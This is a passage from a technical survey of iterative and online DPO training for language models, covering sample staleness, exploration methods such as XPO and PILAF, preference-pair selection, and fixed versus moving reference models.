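Most research on asynchronous training since then has used GRPO or related methods, whose tolerance of stale samples varies widely. *GAC* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO lost accuracy when the samples were 16 updates old and collapsed at 32. A method that adjusts the gradients kept Qwen3-8B at 53.7% with samples 16 updates old, compared with 53.8% for fresh samples. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports stable training on samples up to 128 updates old.

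They trace the instability to importance weights, a few of which grow large enough to dominate the update as samples age. The effective sample size measures how much information remains:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If 99 responses have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 50, the batch is equivalent to only about 8.5 equally weighted responses. The method lowers the learning rate when this number falls. Ordinary DPO has no importance weights, so it avoids this particular problem.

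*Stale but Stable* (2026) points out that a single PPO-style clipping limit tight enough for the oldest samples prevents the policy from learning much from newer ones, while a looser limit gives the oldest samples too much influence. The paper's method varies the limit and performs better when samples are very old. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) replaces the objective with one designed for samples from any policy. It reports high accuracy even with long delays, and faster training and better results than online DPO on mathematics and preference tasks.

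Raw comparisons of old and new samples can mislead because the responses that take longest to generate also end up oldest. In data from the *DORA* (2026) training system, 58.9% of responses from the current policy were correct, compared with 55.6% of those from one version earlier. But the older responses were 47% longer, since harder problems need longer solutions, which often finish generating after a policy update. Among problems of similar difficulty, the gap in accuracy was less than 0.6 points. This shows that a short delay did not make the responses worse, though it doesn't directly measure how well a policy learns from them.

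Samples can also become stale after they are finished. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the delay while a response is being generated from the delay while it waits in a pool to be used. A control method based on this distinction outperformed unfiltered asynchronous training on six mathematics benchmarks while keeping the speed advantage of asynchrony. In iterative DPO, nearly all the delay is waiting time, because every response in a round is finished before training begins.

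How outdated a sample is depends on both the number and the size of the policy updates since it was generated. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the sync interval $s$ and the learning rate together. They trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics, using GRPO without any correction for old samples. As in a round of iterative DPO, the delay grew from zero to $s - 1$ updates and then returned to zero. The table gives the number of updates before the reward suddenly collapsed, which was the same for both models.

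| Learning rate | s = 8 | s = 16 | s = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | stable | 160 | 160 |
| 10⁻⁷ | stable | stable | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on the product of the sync interval and the learning rate. Runs were stable up to a product of about $2.6 \times 10^{-6}$ and collapsed at $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ and above, so doubling the interval roughly halves the highest safe learning rate. This is plausible because the optimiser keeps the size of each step approximately proportional to the learning rate, so the product limits how far the policy can move between syncs.

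Among the runs that collapsed, only the learning rate affected when the collapse happened. At $s = 32$, lowering the rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ postponed the collapse from update 32 to update 320. At $8 \times 10^{-8}$, training was still stable after about 1,400 updates. A short test run can therefore look stable with settings that will fail later. The result may also explain why one of the small GRPO experiments described earlier could safely use each batch for 32 updates while *GAC* found a collapse at the same delay.

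DPO does not seem to have the same limit. A fixed dataset has an infinite sync interval, so under this rule offline DPO would fail at any learning rate. Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics run with $s = 100$ and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ was among their best, although the product of the two was about 30 times the value at which GRPO collapsed. However, they had changed Adam's epsilon to make its steps smaller when gradients are weak, so the learning rates are not directly comparable. Their unstable instruction-following run had the same interval and learning rate but kept the usual epsilon.

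## Choosing which responses to label

Fresh samples match what the model now writes, so they rarely contain an answer that the model rarely gives. Suppose that one excellent kind of answer has a probability of one in a million, $p = 10^{-6}$, on every prompt. With $K$ samples on each of $N$ prompts, the chance that it appears at least once is

$$1 - (1-p)^{KN} \approx 1 - e^{-pKN}.$$

Sampling eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts produces 160,000 responses and a 15% chance of seeing the answer at least once. Three such rounds raise the chance to 38%, assuming that training on other answers leaves $p$ unchanged. Reaching 95% takes about three million responses, or 19 rounds.

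The strength of the KL penalty, $\beta$, determines whether the missing answer matters. If its reward is 1 higher than every other answer's, the optimal policy would produce it only about 2% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$, but 99.8% of the time at $\beta = 0.05$. At the lower value, a learner whose data never includes that answer misses almost everything the optimal policy would produce.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, proved that online DPO can fail in this way in every round. In their example, a prompt has two responses and the reference model rarely writes the better one. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, there is a reference model for which, with constant probability, every policy online DPO produces scores at least 1/8 below the best possible until it has collected more than $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ pairs. That is about 260 pairs at $\beta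 = 0.02$, 134,000 at $\beta = 0.01$ and 36 billion at $\beta = 0.005$. Refreshing the samples more often does not help, because the data is already on-policy. The result also holds for iterative and offline DPO.

### A second policy that gathers information

In Xiong and colleagues' version of the loop, two policies each write one response in a pair, and they have different tasks. The main policy is the best one for a reward fitted to all the comparisons so far. The second policy only has to make the comparison informative, so it doesn't matter if its answers are worse.

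To measure information, they assume that the reward is a linear function of a response's features. A matrix $\Sigma$ sums the outer products of the feature differences in all past pairs, and the uncertainty about a new difference $\delta$ is $\sqrt{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta}$. Suppose 100 past pairs differed only in length, by one unit each, and one pair differed only in formality, also by one unit. The uncertainty is then 0.1 for a unit of length and 1 for a unit of formality, so the second policy should write answers that differ from the main policy's in formality.

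For a prompt $x$, the second policy $\pi_2$ maximises

$$U(\pi_2) = c\,\sqrt{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta}, \qquad \delta = \phi(x,\pi_2) - \phi(x,\pi_1), \qquad \text{subject to } \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2 \,\|\, \pi_1) \le U(\pi_2),$$

where $\phi(x,\pi)$ is the average feature vector of a policy's responses and $c$ is a constant from the statistical analysis. The constraint allows the second policy to move away from the main one only as far as the information is worth. With high probability, the optimal policy satisfies this constraint in every round.

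With $d$ features, the main policy comes within about $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in some round after roughly $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, ignoring logarithms and a factor that depends on the size of the rewards. This guarantee holds without assumptions about the coverage of the starting data. However, the number of rounds grows slightly faster than $d$. Ten features require about 36 rounds, while the practical recipes stop after three or four.

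Nobody has a formula for $\Sigma$ in a large neural network, so Xiong and colleagues suggest substitutes. One is to have the second policy return the best of $n$ samples from the main policy. Its KL divergence from the main policy is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.2 for eight samples, so it stays close to the main policy, as required. But it explores weakly, because choosing the best of eight makes a response at most eight times as likely. A response with a one-in-a-million chance under the main policy would have at most an eight-in-a-million chance under the second.

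Their main experiment took the second response from the initial model, so it did not test active exploration either. They recommend this option when the starting dataset is already diverse. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 25,000 existing comparisons and 52,000 new ones, collected over three rounds, and compared it with offline DPO on 77,000 existing comparisons. A larger reward model supplied the labels and the final scores. The average score was 2.67 for the iterative method and 2.15 for offline DPO. GPT-4 preferred the iterative model's answer on 42 of 100 prompts and offline DPO's on 13, with 45 ties.

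Another method in the same experiment reached 2.59 without new labels from the larger model. It used rejection sampling, which draws responses from the initial model and keeps each one with a probability that falls as its learned reward falls. The kept responses follow the optimal policy for that reward. But if a typical response scores 1 below the best one and $\beta = 0.1$, the method keeps only about one in 22,000. Xiong and colleagues therefore approached the optimal policy in stages, weakening the KL penalty a little each time. With eleven stages, each would keep about 40% of its samples. The single-stage version scored 2.25, so on this evidence, reaching better responses gradually accounts for more of the gain than new labels do.

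They also ran three rounds of the best-of-eight approach on a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, which reached a length-controlled win rate of 24.2% on AlpacaEval 2. They compared this with offline DPO but not with iterative DPO on ordinary samples, so it is unknown how much the selection contributed.

### Adding optimism to the loss

Xie and colleagues build exploration into training instead. Their method, exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), minimises the DPO loss plus one extra term:

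$$\sum_{i} \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}^{(i)} + \alpha \sum_{i} \log \pi_\theta(\tilde y_i \mid x_i),$$

where the responses $\tilde y_i$ come from the reference model. The term lowers the probability of these familiar responses as far as the recorded preferences allow, and the probability moves to less familiar ones.

The link to optimism comes from the equation behind DPO, in which the reward of a response equals its implicit reward plus $\beta \log Z(x)$. For the optimal policy, $\beta \log Z(x)$ is also the highest value of the RLHF objective that any policy can reach on prompt $x$. If a familiar response has a known reward, a lower implicit reward for it means a higher $\beta \log Z(x)$. Giving familiar responses little probability therefore amounts to assuming that better ones exist.

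In the three-response example, Policies 1 and 2 have the same DPO loss, but the average log probability of the reference model's responses is −1.08 under Policy 1 and −3.46 under Policy 2. The bonus favours Policy 2, which generates the unjudged response C 95% of the time.

XPO then pairs a response from the current policy with one from the reference model. As a result, 86% of the pairs compare C with something else, compared with 9.5% if Policy 2 generated both responses. Xie and colleagues report that taking both responses from the current policy can prevent adequate exploration even if the reference model has good coverage.

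Their theorem bounds the number of comparisons by a constant times $C_{\text{cov}}/\varepsilon^2$, where $C_{\text{cov}}$ measures coverage under the best possible sampling distribution, however poor the reference model is. In the two-response example, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is at most 2, because a sampler that writes each response half the time covers every policy. The theorem assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the new loss. The added term makes this loss non-convex even for simple policies, and Xie and colleagues expect the minimisation to get harder as $\beta$ shrinks, which is when exploration matters most.

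They tested XPO with the three-round recipe of Dong and colleagues, but with two responses per prompt.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.1 | 9.4 | 73.5 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 27.3 | 24.9 | 72.9 |
| XPO, round 3 | 29.4 | 27.2 | 76.0 |
| Dong and colleagues' final model | 31.7 | 23.1 | 78.6 |

XPO beat iterative DPO by about 2 points on the two chat benchmarks, but separate runs can differ by 3 to 4 points, according to the paper. XPO was slightly behind iterative DPO after the first round. The model by Dong and colleagues did at least as well as XPO on two of the three tests by using four times as many responses per prompt and pairing the best with the worst.

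*Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) derives nearly the same term from a different starting point. Many reward models can fit the same comparisons equally well. The paper's objective prefers the one whose best response has the highest reward, so that sampling from the matching policy tests that prediction of high reward. The method raised the length-controlled win rate by 16.2 points for Zephyr and 11.8 points for Llama 3 8B Instruct. These gains over the starting models include the effect of ordinary DPO.

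### Sampling on both sides of the current policy

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, keep the DPO loss and change only the samples. Half of the pairs come from the current policy as usual. In the other half, one response comes from a policy that has moved further from the reference model and the other from a policy that has moved back towards it:

$$\pi^+ \propto \pi_\theta\, e^{\hat r} = \pi_\theta \left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\beta}, \qquad \pi^- \propto \pi_\theta\, e^{-\hat r} = \pi_\theta \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}\right)^{\beta}.$$

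In practice, these formulas are applied one token at a time. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and training has raised the probability of one of them from 10% to 50%. With $\beta = 0.1$, $\pi^+$ gives that token a probability of 55% and $\pi^-$ gives it 45%. These changes are small for each token but add up over a long response.

This mixture corrects a mismatch between the DPO loss and the RLHF objective. DPO does little to fix an error in the reward gap when the verdict is already nearly certain, so the mixture samples pairs with large gaps more often. Its exact version weights each pair's ordinary sampling probability in proportion to $2 + e^{\Delta} + e^{-\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the pair's implicit reward gap. This weight is the reciprocal of the sigmoid's slope at $\Delta$. Relative to pairs with no gap, pairs with a gap of 2 are therefore 2.4 times as common as under ordinary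 sampling. Feng and colleagues prove that the DPO gradient then points in the direction that improves the RLHF objective, up to a second-order error.

The experiments tested the practical version of PILAF on Llama 3.1 8B, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a reward model in place of human labellers. In the first round, the policy and the reference model are identical, so PILAF is equivalent to ordinary sampling. The comparison therefore covers only the second round, and every run started from the same first-round model.

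| Source of the two responses | Reward | KL divergence | RLHF objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | −10.16 | 35.2 | −13.68 |
| Best and worst of 8 by implicit reward | −10.13 | 32.4 | −13.37 |
| Current policy and reference model, with XPO's loss | −10.51 | 22.9 | −12.80 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −12.30 |

PILAF reached the final reward of the other methods with about 40% less training time and about 40% fewer labels. Half of its pairs require running both models for every token, so an average pair takes 1.5 times as much compute to generate, and using 40% fewer pairs would reduce generation compute by only about 10%. The method is therefore most attractive when expert labels are the main expense. The same reward model supplied the labels and the final scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would prefer the results.

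### Labelling only the informative pairs

Another way to reduce the number of labels needed is to generate many responses and choose only a few pairs for the labeller. The usual best-versus-worst pairing requires a score for every response, which is little work for a reward model but a lot for people. Eight responses form 28 pairs, and Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) asked in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* which pair is most worth labelling.

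They ranked pairs of responses by the margin between their implicit rewards, which can be computed without labels. A small margin means the model is unsure which response the labeller will prefer. They trained Llama 3 8B, again with a reward model as the labeller. Pairs with the smallest margins gave better results than random pairs, and pairs with the largest margins gave the worst results. This was true both when they chose one pair per prompt and when they chose from the whole collection of pairs.

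With one pair chosen per prompt, the implicit reward correctly predicted the verdict for 63% of the large-margin pairs and 55% of the small-margin pairs. The large-margin pairs therefore provided less new information, and adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest margins to the other 15,000 lowered the win rate.

Over several rounds, training on small-margin pairs kept improving the model, while training on random pairs brought little or no further gain. Yang and colleagues also found that using more of the labelling budget in early rounds than in late ones worked better. This partly agrees with the coverage theorem, which calls for large early batches but also a large final one.

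Small margins seem to conflict with Razin and colleagues' finding that pairs of similar responses can make both less likely. The statistical analysis by Feng and colleagues suggests a way to satisfy both. The information in a label is proportional to

$$\sigma(\Delta)\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\|g\|^2,$$

where $\Delta$ is the true reward gap and $g$ is the difference between the gradients of the two rewards with respect to the model's weights. (The full expression is a matrix, and this is its overall size.) The product of sigmoids is 0.25 for equally good responses, 0.10 for a gap of 2 and 0.02 for a gap of 4. But if the responses are nearly identical, $g$ is close to zero and the label teaches almost nothing. The most useful pairs are thus close in quality and different in content. They are also the pairs on which human labellers are most likely to disagree, a cost that a reward model with fixed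 preferences does not reproduce.

### A two-round design

Kim and colleagues develop the theory of deliberate sampling furthest. In each of two rounds, half of the samples come from the current policy and half from a distribution computed before training starts. This distribution is based on a G-optimal design, a statistical method for designing experiments. It spreads the samples over possible responses to minimize the largest uncertainty about any response.

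The designed samples in the first round measure every feature well enough to give the resulting policy good coverage. In the second round, that policy's own samples then provide accuracy on the responses that matter. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, each round needs about

$$\frac{d R^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

pairs, where $R$ again bounds the distance between the starting model and the target. The coverage constant, which could be as large as $e^{2R}$, has disappeared. The algorithm by Xiong and colleagues avoids it too, but needs at least on the order of $d$ rounds and has to recompute its exploring policy after each one.

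The design can't be used in practice with a language model. It requires fixed features, but a neural network's features change during training. It also requires solving an optimisation problem over all possible responses, separately for each prompt, and Kim and colleagues leave open whether this can be avoided. Even with a solution, someone would have to produce the chosen responses, and the model might almost never write some of them. The paper's language model experiments test simpler methods. Kim and colleagues also object that most exploration methods require objectives that are often impractical to optimise.

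### Optimism between rounds and pessimism within them

Optimism seems to contradict the pessimistic methods for training on a fixed dataset, which penalize responses when there is little evidence about them. In the three-response example, Policy 1 scores higher under χPO, while Policy 2 scores higher under XPO's bonus.

Optimism and pessimism can both be right because they suit different purposes. Suppose the estimated reward of response A is 1.0, give or take 0.1, and that of response C is 0.6, give or take 0.8. A pessimist compares the lower ends, 0.9 and −0.2, and chooses A, while an optimist compares the upper ends, 1.1 and 1.4, and chooses C. A is the safer response to give a user, but C is more useful to send to a labeller, since even a bad result uses only one label and reduces the uncertainty about C. After enough labels, the ranges are so narrow that the optimist and the pessimist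 choose the same response.

Zhang and colleagues point out that several methods from the same period add a likelihood term to the DPO loss, some as an optimistic adjustment for online learning and others as a pessimistic one for offline learning. The two adjustments can differ only in the sign of this term. The pessimistic one raises the probability of well-supported responses, which keeps the policy near the data, while the optimistic one lowers it, which moves the policy away from the data.

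In iterative DPO, the model trained in one round also samples responses for the next, so a single model may have to serve both purposes. A sensible schedule would use optimism in rounds followed by more labelling and pessimism in the last round, because no labeller can correct mistakes after it. Developers could also train two models from the same data. XPO returns the policy that does best on validation data, even if it isn't from the last round.

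### When other models' responses work better

Using a dataset written by other models is an easy way to explore, because an answer that is rare for one model may be common for another. Sun and colleagues, whose one-round results differed widely between models, also ran two rounds in every order. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. "Dataset" means responses from a mixture of other models.

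| Round 1, then round 2 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Dataset, dataset | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Dataset, own responses | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own responses, dataset | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own responses, own responses | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama 3 did best with its own responses throughout. For Zephyr, two rounds on its own responses gave the worst result, and starting with the dataset raised the final score by 14 points. Phi-2 barely improved with any combination. Qwen2.5 1.5B and Pythia 6.9B also did better with the dataset in every comparison. However, Pythia's scores stayed below 3%, so the differences between them mean little.

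The pattern fits Sun and colleagues' two-stage explanation, in which the model first learns what the labeller likes and dislikes from varied responses, and the quality of the responses matters more later. To check it, they trained Zephyr on responses from Llama 3, which were better than the dataset's but less varied. In the first round, Llama 3's responses added 5.4 points, less than half as much as the dataset did. In a second round, after training on the dataset, they added 8.6 points, nearly three times as much as training on more of the dataset did, but less than Zephyr's own responses did.

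They also propose a test to run before a round. For each prompt, a preference model compares two of the current model's responses with two from the dataset, and training uses whichever source wins more often. Llama 3's own responses won 62% of these comparisons at the start, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. (The paper's definition of the score reverses the two sources, but its algorithm and results fit the reading given here.) After one round of training on the dataset, Zephyr's share rose to 66%, which correctly predicted that Zephyr should switch to training on its own responses.

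Across the five models, the test picked the better source in 14 of 15 cases. It failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses. Zephyr's responses won 58% of comparisons with the dataset's, but training next on the dataset added 8.5 points, while training on Zephyr's own responses added 5.5. Sun and colleagues attribute the failure to response quality, since Zephyr's responses won only 46% of comparisons after a correction for length. The test also measures only which responses the labeller prefers, not how varied they are, although the explanation for the early stage depends on variety.

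The best order may also depend on the loss. SLiC-HF stops widening the gap between two responses once it is large enough. With this loss, training on the dataset and then on the model's own responses raised Zephyr's score to 25.3% but lowered Llama 3's to 12.7%, about half its starting score.

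## Which model each round starts from and is compared with

Between rounds, developers can change the weights training starts from and the reference model in the DPO loss, as well as the responses and labels. Many recipes use the latest model as both the starting point and the reference, but the two can differ. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, the online runs on general instructions continued from the latest weights but kept the original model as the reference.

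The reference model determines which policy minimises the loss, and the starting weights determine where training begins. If every round reached a unique minimum, the starting weights would not matter. In practice, rounds usually stop earlier, so both choices affect the result.

In the blue sky example, training in round 1 raised the implicit reward gap between responses B and D to 1.1. If the same pair appears again in round 2, its starting loss depends on the reference model. Measured against the original model, the gap is still 1.1 and the loss starts at 0.287. If the latest model is the reference instead, the gap is back at zero, the loss starts at 0.693, and the first update is twice as strong. The model then learns the same preference again, in addition to what it learned in round 1.

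### The target under each reference

Suppose that every round finds the optimal policy for the same reward $r$. With a fixed reference, the result is the same each time:

$$\pi_1 = \pi_2 = \dots = \pi_K \propto \pi_0\, e^{r/\beta}.$$

With a moving reference, each round multiplies the previous result by $e^{r/\beta}$ again:

$$\pi_K \propto \pi_{K-1}\, e^{r/\beta} \propto \dots \propto \pi_0\, e^{K r/\beta}.$$

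So $K$ rounds are equivalent to a single round with $\beta/K$ in place of $\beta$. For example, ten rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ give the same model as one round at $\beta = 0.01$.

Suppose a prompt has two responses, the original model writes the better one with odds of 1 to 4, and one exact round multiplies those odds by $e$. The table shows how often the policy writes the better response.

| Exact rounds | Fixed reference | Moving reference |
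|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 40% | 65% |
| 3 | 40% | 83% |
| 4 | 40% | 93% |

These numbers may reflect only a very slight preference by the labeller. At $\beta = 0.1$, a factor of $e$ corresponds to a reward gap of 0.1, and a Bradley-Terry labeller would choose the better response only 52.5% of the time. After four rounds with a moving reference, the policy's change from the original model implies a preference of 60%, and after ten rounds 73%. Kim and colleagues advise against a moving reference because this process never settles. In the limit, the policy produces only the response with the highest reward and no longer represents how strongly people prefer one answer to another.

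Real rounds do not all learn the same reward. He, Yuan and Gu (2024), in *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, give a version of the formula that allows for this. If $r_t$ is the implicit reward learned in round $t$, measured against that round's reference, then

$$\pi_K \propto \pi_0 \exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{t=1}^{K} r_t\Big).$$

The errors in $r_t$ also add up over $K$ rounds. Independent errors partly cancel, so their total grows roughly with $\sqrt{K}$, while the true reward grows with $K$. But an error that recurs in every round, such as a reward model's bias toward long answers, grows as fast as the true reward.

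### One target or repeated improvement

With a fixed reference, each round estimates the same policy. Later rounds help because the first estimate is inexact and because better samples make the next estimate more accurate, as in the coverage theorem.

With a moving reference, each round is a step of mirror descent, an optimisation method that repeatedly improves the current solution while penalising distance from it. $\beta$ sets the step size, with a smaller $\beta$ giving a larger step. He and colleagues bound how far the resulting policy falls short of one that always produces the best response. One term of the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to $\beta/K$. The other comes from limited data and grows with the number of rounds, so adding rounds without enough data in each can weaken the guarantee.

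They also add momentum, which extends each round's change by some fraction before the next round begins. If that fraction is 0.5, three rounds, each solved exactly, move the policy as far as 4.25 rounds without momentum. On Mistral 7B, three rounds with momentum reached a length-controlled win rate of 31.7% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 30.0% for iterative DPO. The gain is small, and a lower $\beta$ might have had a similar effect.

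Which approach is better depends on the purpose of the KL penalty. Xiong and colleagues keep the original model as the reference in every round because they want a policy that balances reward against closeness to that model. They liken a moving reference to policy-gradient methods, which maximise reward without such a penalty. A moving reference may be acceptable when a program checks the answers and the variety of responses matters little, but it is riskier when the reward comes from a learned model whose flaws the policy can exploit. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that a fixed reference can limit performance, since it penalises every departure from a model that training is supposed to improve.

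Developers can avoid overshooting with a moving reference by planning the number of rounds. If each round is solved exactly and uses the same reward, the values of $1/\beta$ add up, so four rounds at $\beta = 0.4$ end at the same policy as one round at $\beta = 0.1$. Xiong and colleagues' staged rejection sampling similarly moves toward its target policy in stages.

*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) uses mirror descent to handle circular preferences. Its guarantee covers the last policy, so the method can return that policy directly, whereas DNO's guarantee covers only the average over all rounds.

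### Moving the reference without new data

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, updated the reference model during training on a fixed dataset, so their results cannot be due to new responses. One version blended a fraction of the current weights into the reference after every update, and the other copied the current weights into it at regular intervals. On Reddit summaries, the best win rate for a 6.9B Pythia model was 8.4 points higher than with ordinary DPO. Llama 3 8B gained up to 9.5 points on general chat benchmarks.

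They attribute the gains to the shape of the loss. Part of its curvature is proportional to $\sigma(\Delta)\,\sigma(-\Delta)$, which shrinks towards zero as the implicit reward gap $\Delta$ widens. If the preferred responses have begun to lose probability by then, the flat loss makes the decline hard to reverse. Resetting the reference restores the curvature. In a small test problem, ordinary DPO moved probability to responses outside the data, while both versions with a moving reference moved it towards the preferred responses.

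Moving the reference also weakens the penalty for diverging from the original model, as would lowering $\beta$. But in tests on a 2.8B model, responses from versions trained with a moving reference scored higher even at the same KL divergence from the original. This makes it more likely that the reference accounts for part of the gap between offline and online DPO in Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs.

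### Length collapse on mathematics

The same experiments provide the strongest case for a moving reference in online training. When Lanchantin and colleagues kept the original reference throughout online DPO, the responses collapsed to very short lengths and the validation reward fell. Faster training made this more likely.

The proposed explanation is based on the length of the model's answers, which were either very short or very long. Early in training, the short answers were more often correct, so favouring them raised the reward. In unstable runs the model came to favour short answers far too strongly, while in stable runs it gradually learned to write longer solutions.

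With general instructions, responses instead grew longer, because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores. The team therefore corrected for length when choosing which checkpoint to keep.

### Five rounds of REBEL

The evidence against a moving reference comes mainly from a relative of DPO. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, train on numerical scores instead of verdicts. In each round, the loss on a pair is

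$$\Big(\big[\hat r_t(x,y) - \hat r_t(x,y')\big] - \big[r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big]\Big)^2,$$

where $\hat r_t$ is the implicit reward measured against the latest policy. The loss reaches zero when the implicit gap equals the reward model's gap, so each round has a definite finishing point, and exact rounds compound exactly as in the formula above.

In theory, the expected reward never falls from one round to the next if each round is carried out exactly. With realistic errors, the paper guarantees only that at least one of the policies produced is good, and it may not be the last one. Two experiments with Llama 3 8B Instruct are consistent with that weaker guarantee. The first two columns of results come from the original paper, which paired the best and worst of five responses. The other two come from Kim and colleagues, who sampled two responses per prompt and also tested a calibrated version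 of the method. "LC" is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Round | REBEL, LC | REBEL, Arena-Hard | Kim and colleagues' REBEL, LC | Calibrated version, LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 22.9 | 22.3 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| 1 | 48.3 | 34.5 | 40.8 | 39.0 |
| 2 | 50.0 | 30.4 | 43.0 | 42.2 |
| 3 | 49.7 | 30.0 | 43.8 | 42.7 |
| 4 | – | – | 43.6 | 43.9 |
| 5 | – | – | 42.9 | 44.1 |

(The two teams' scores are not directly comparable, as the different starting values for the same model show.)

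Kim and colleagues interpret the decline after round 3 as the degeneration expected from compounding. Gao and colleagues had suggested that the decline in their own runs came from overfitting to the training prompts, which they reused in every round.

The $\beta$ settings make compounding a doubtful explanation. Kim and colleagues followed the original paper's schedule, with $\beta$ at $10^{-6}$ in round 1, $10^{-4}$ in round 2 and $10^{-2}$ in later rounds. If the rounds were exact, round 1 would account for 99% of the total change and rounds 4 and 5 together for only 0.02%, far too little to lower the score. But no real round comes close to exact at $\beta = 10^{-6}$, because an exact round would multiply the odds by $e^{1000}$ for a score gap of 0.001. The policy may still drift too far over several incomplete rounds, but the formula can't be used to predict when that would happen.

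The decline is also only 0.9 points, less than the variation of 3 to 4 points between separate runs that Xie and colleagues reported for the same kind of benchmark. Kim and colleagues stopped their fixed-reference methods after three rounds in this experiment, when REBEL too was still improving. The 4.5-point fall on Arena-Hard in the original paper is more worrying, although it began in round 2, while the AlpacaEval score was still rising.

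### Penalties towards both models

The calibrated version moves the reference but subtracts part of the accumulated implicit reward from the reward model's score:

$$r_t(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta_c \log \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

A response that earlier rounds have already made much more likely thus gets less reward in the next one. Expanding the objective shows that this is the same as splitting the KL penalty in two, with weight $\beta_c$ on staying close to the original model and $\beta - \beta_c$ on staying close to the latest one. The reference is effectively fixed at the original model when $\beta_c = \beta$, and is the latest model when $\beta_c = 0$. For values in between, if each round is solved exactly, the policy converges to $\pi_0\, e^{r/\beta_c}$, so the effect of the reward doesn't compound indefinitely.

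Kim and colleagues set $\beta_c$ to 0.0003, so at $\beta = 0.01$ only 3% of the penalty pointed towards the original model. They chose this small value for stability. The correction is so weak that it's hard to be sure it caused the steadier scores.

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also uses two penalties, in a setting with general preferences, and proves that they are equivalent to one penalty towards a mixture of the two models. In the two-response example, two penalties, each as strong as the original one, would raise the probability of the better response from 20% to 29%, 35%, 37% and 39% over four rounds. The policy approaches the fixed-reference target of 40% in smaller steps and never passes it. The paper's convergence bound is best for the largest possible step, which would finish in a single round, so smaller steps make sense only because real rounds are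 inexact.

A cruder compromise is to update the reference only until its divergence from the original model reaches a set limit, then freeze it. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) does this for diffusion models that generate images. It reports that a freely updated reference can lose its ability to generate good images. The reference then no longer restrains the model in training, and that model degenerates too.

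### Why the findings disagree

The task alone does not explain why a fixed reference failed on mathematics. Lanchantin and colleagues also trained one model on both mathematics and general instructions with a fixed reference. It solved 57.3% of the Math500 problems, compared with 58.7% for a model trained on mathematics alone with a moving reference. Their GRPO runs on mathematics also succeeded with the original reference. The mixed run had general prompts in every batch and a limit on gradient size that was ten times stricter, and either difference could have prevented a collapse.

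An answer checker never prefers a wrong answer to a right one, so no finite reward gap fits its labels. The same is true of a reward model that always picks the response with the higher score. With either kind of label, the reference doesn't give DPO a definite target. A fixed reference still weakens the updates on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin, but it doesn't set a point where the policy stops changing. The labeller also influences the direction of any drift, which was towards short answers in the mathematics runs and long ones with the reward model.

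The sync interval changes what $\beta$ does. If the reference is replaced after every update, the implicit reward gap is zero at the start of each one, and the gradient of the DPO loss is always

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

The KL penalty is gone, and a larger $\beta$ makes the update stronger instead of limiting how far the policy moves. Thousands of such syncs move the policy much less than thousands of exact rounds would, because a single update barely changes it. Each REBEL round covered a whole dataset, so five rounds could move the policy a long way.

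The two findings therefore probably describe different failures. Training suddenly became unstable within one run when the reference was fixed, while a moving reference may allow slow drift over several large rounds. *BPO*, an earlier paper cited by Lanchantin and colleagues, found that more frequent reference updates also helped on tasks without checkable answers, so a split between mathematics and chat is too simple an explanation. Running both kinds of reference for many rounds with the same prompts, labeller and sync interval would settle the question. Until then, a fixed reference is the safer default when a learned reward model supplies the labels, and a moving one is reasonable for checked answers if developers watch response length.

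### Restarting from the original weights

Restarting every round from the original weights limits drift more directly. What passes from one round to the next is then only the data. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether this stops a model's quirks from growing. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.)

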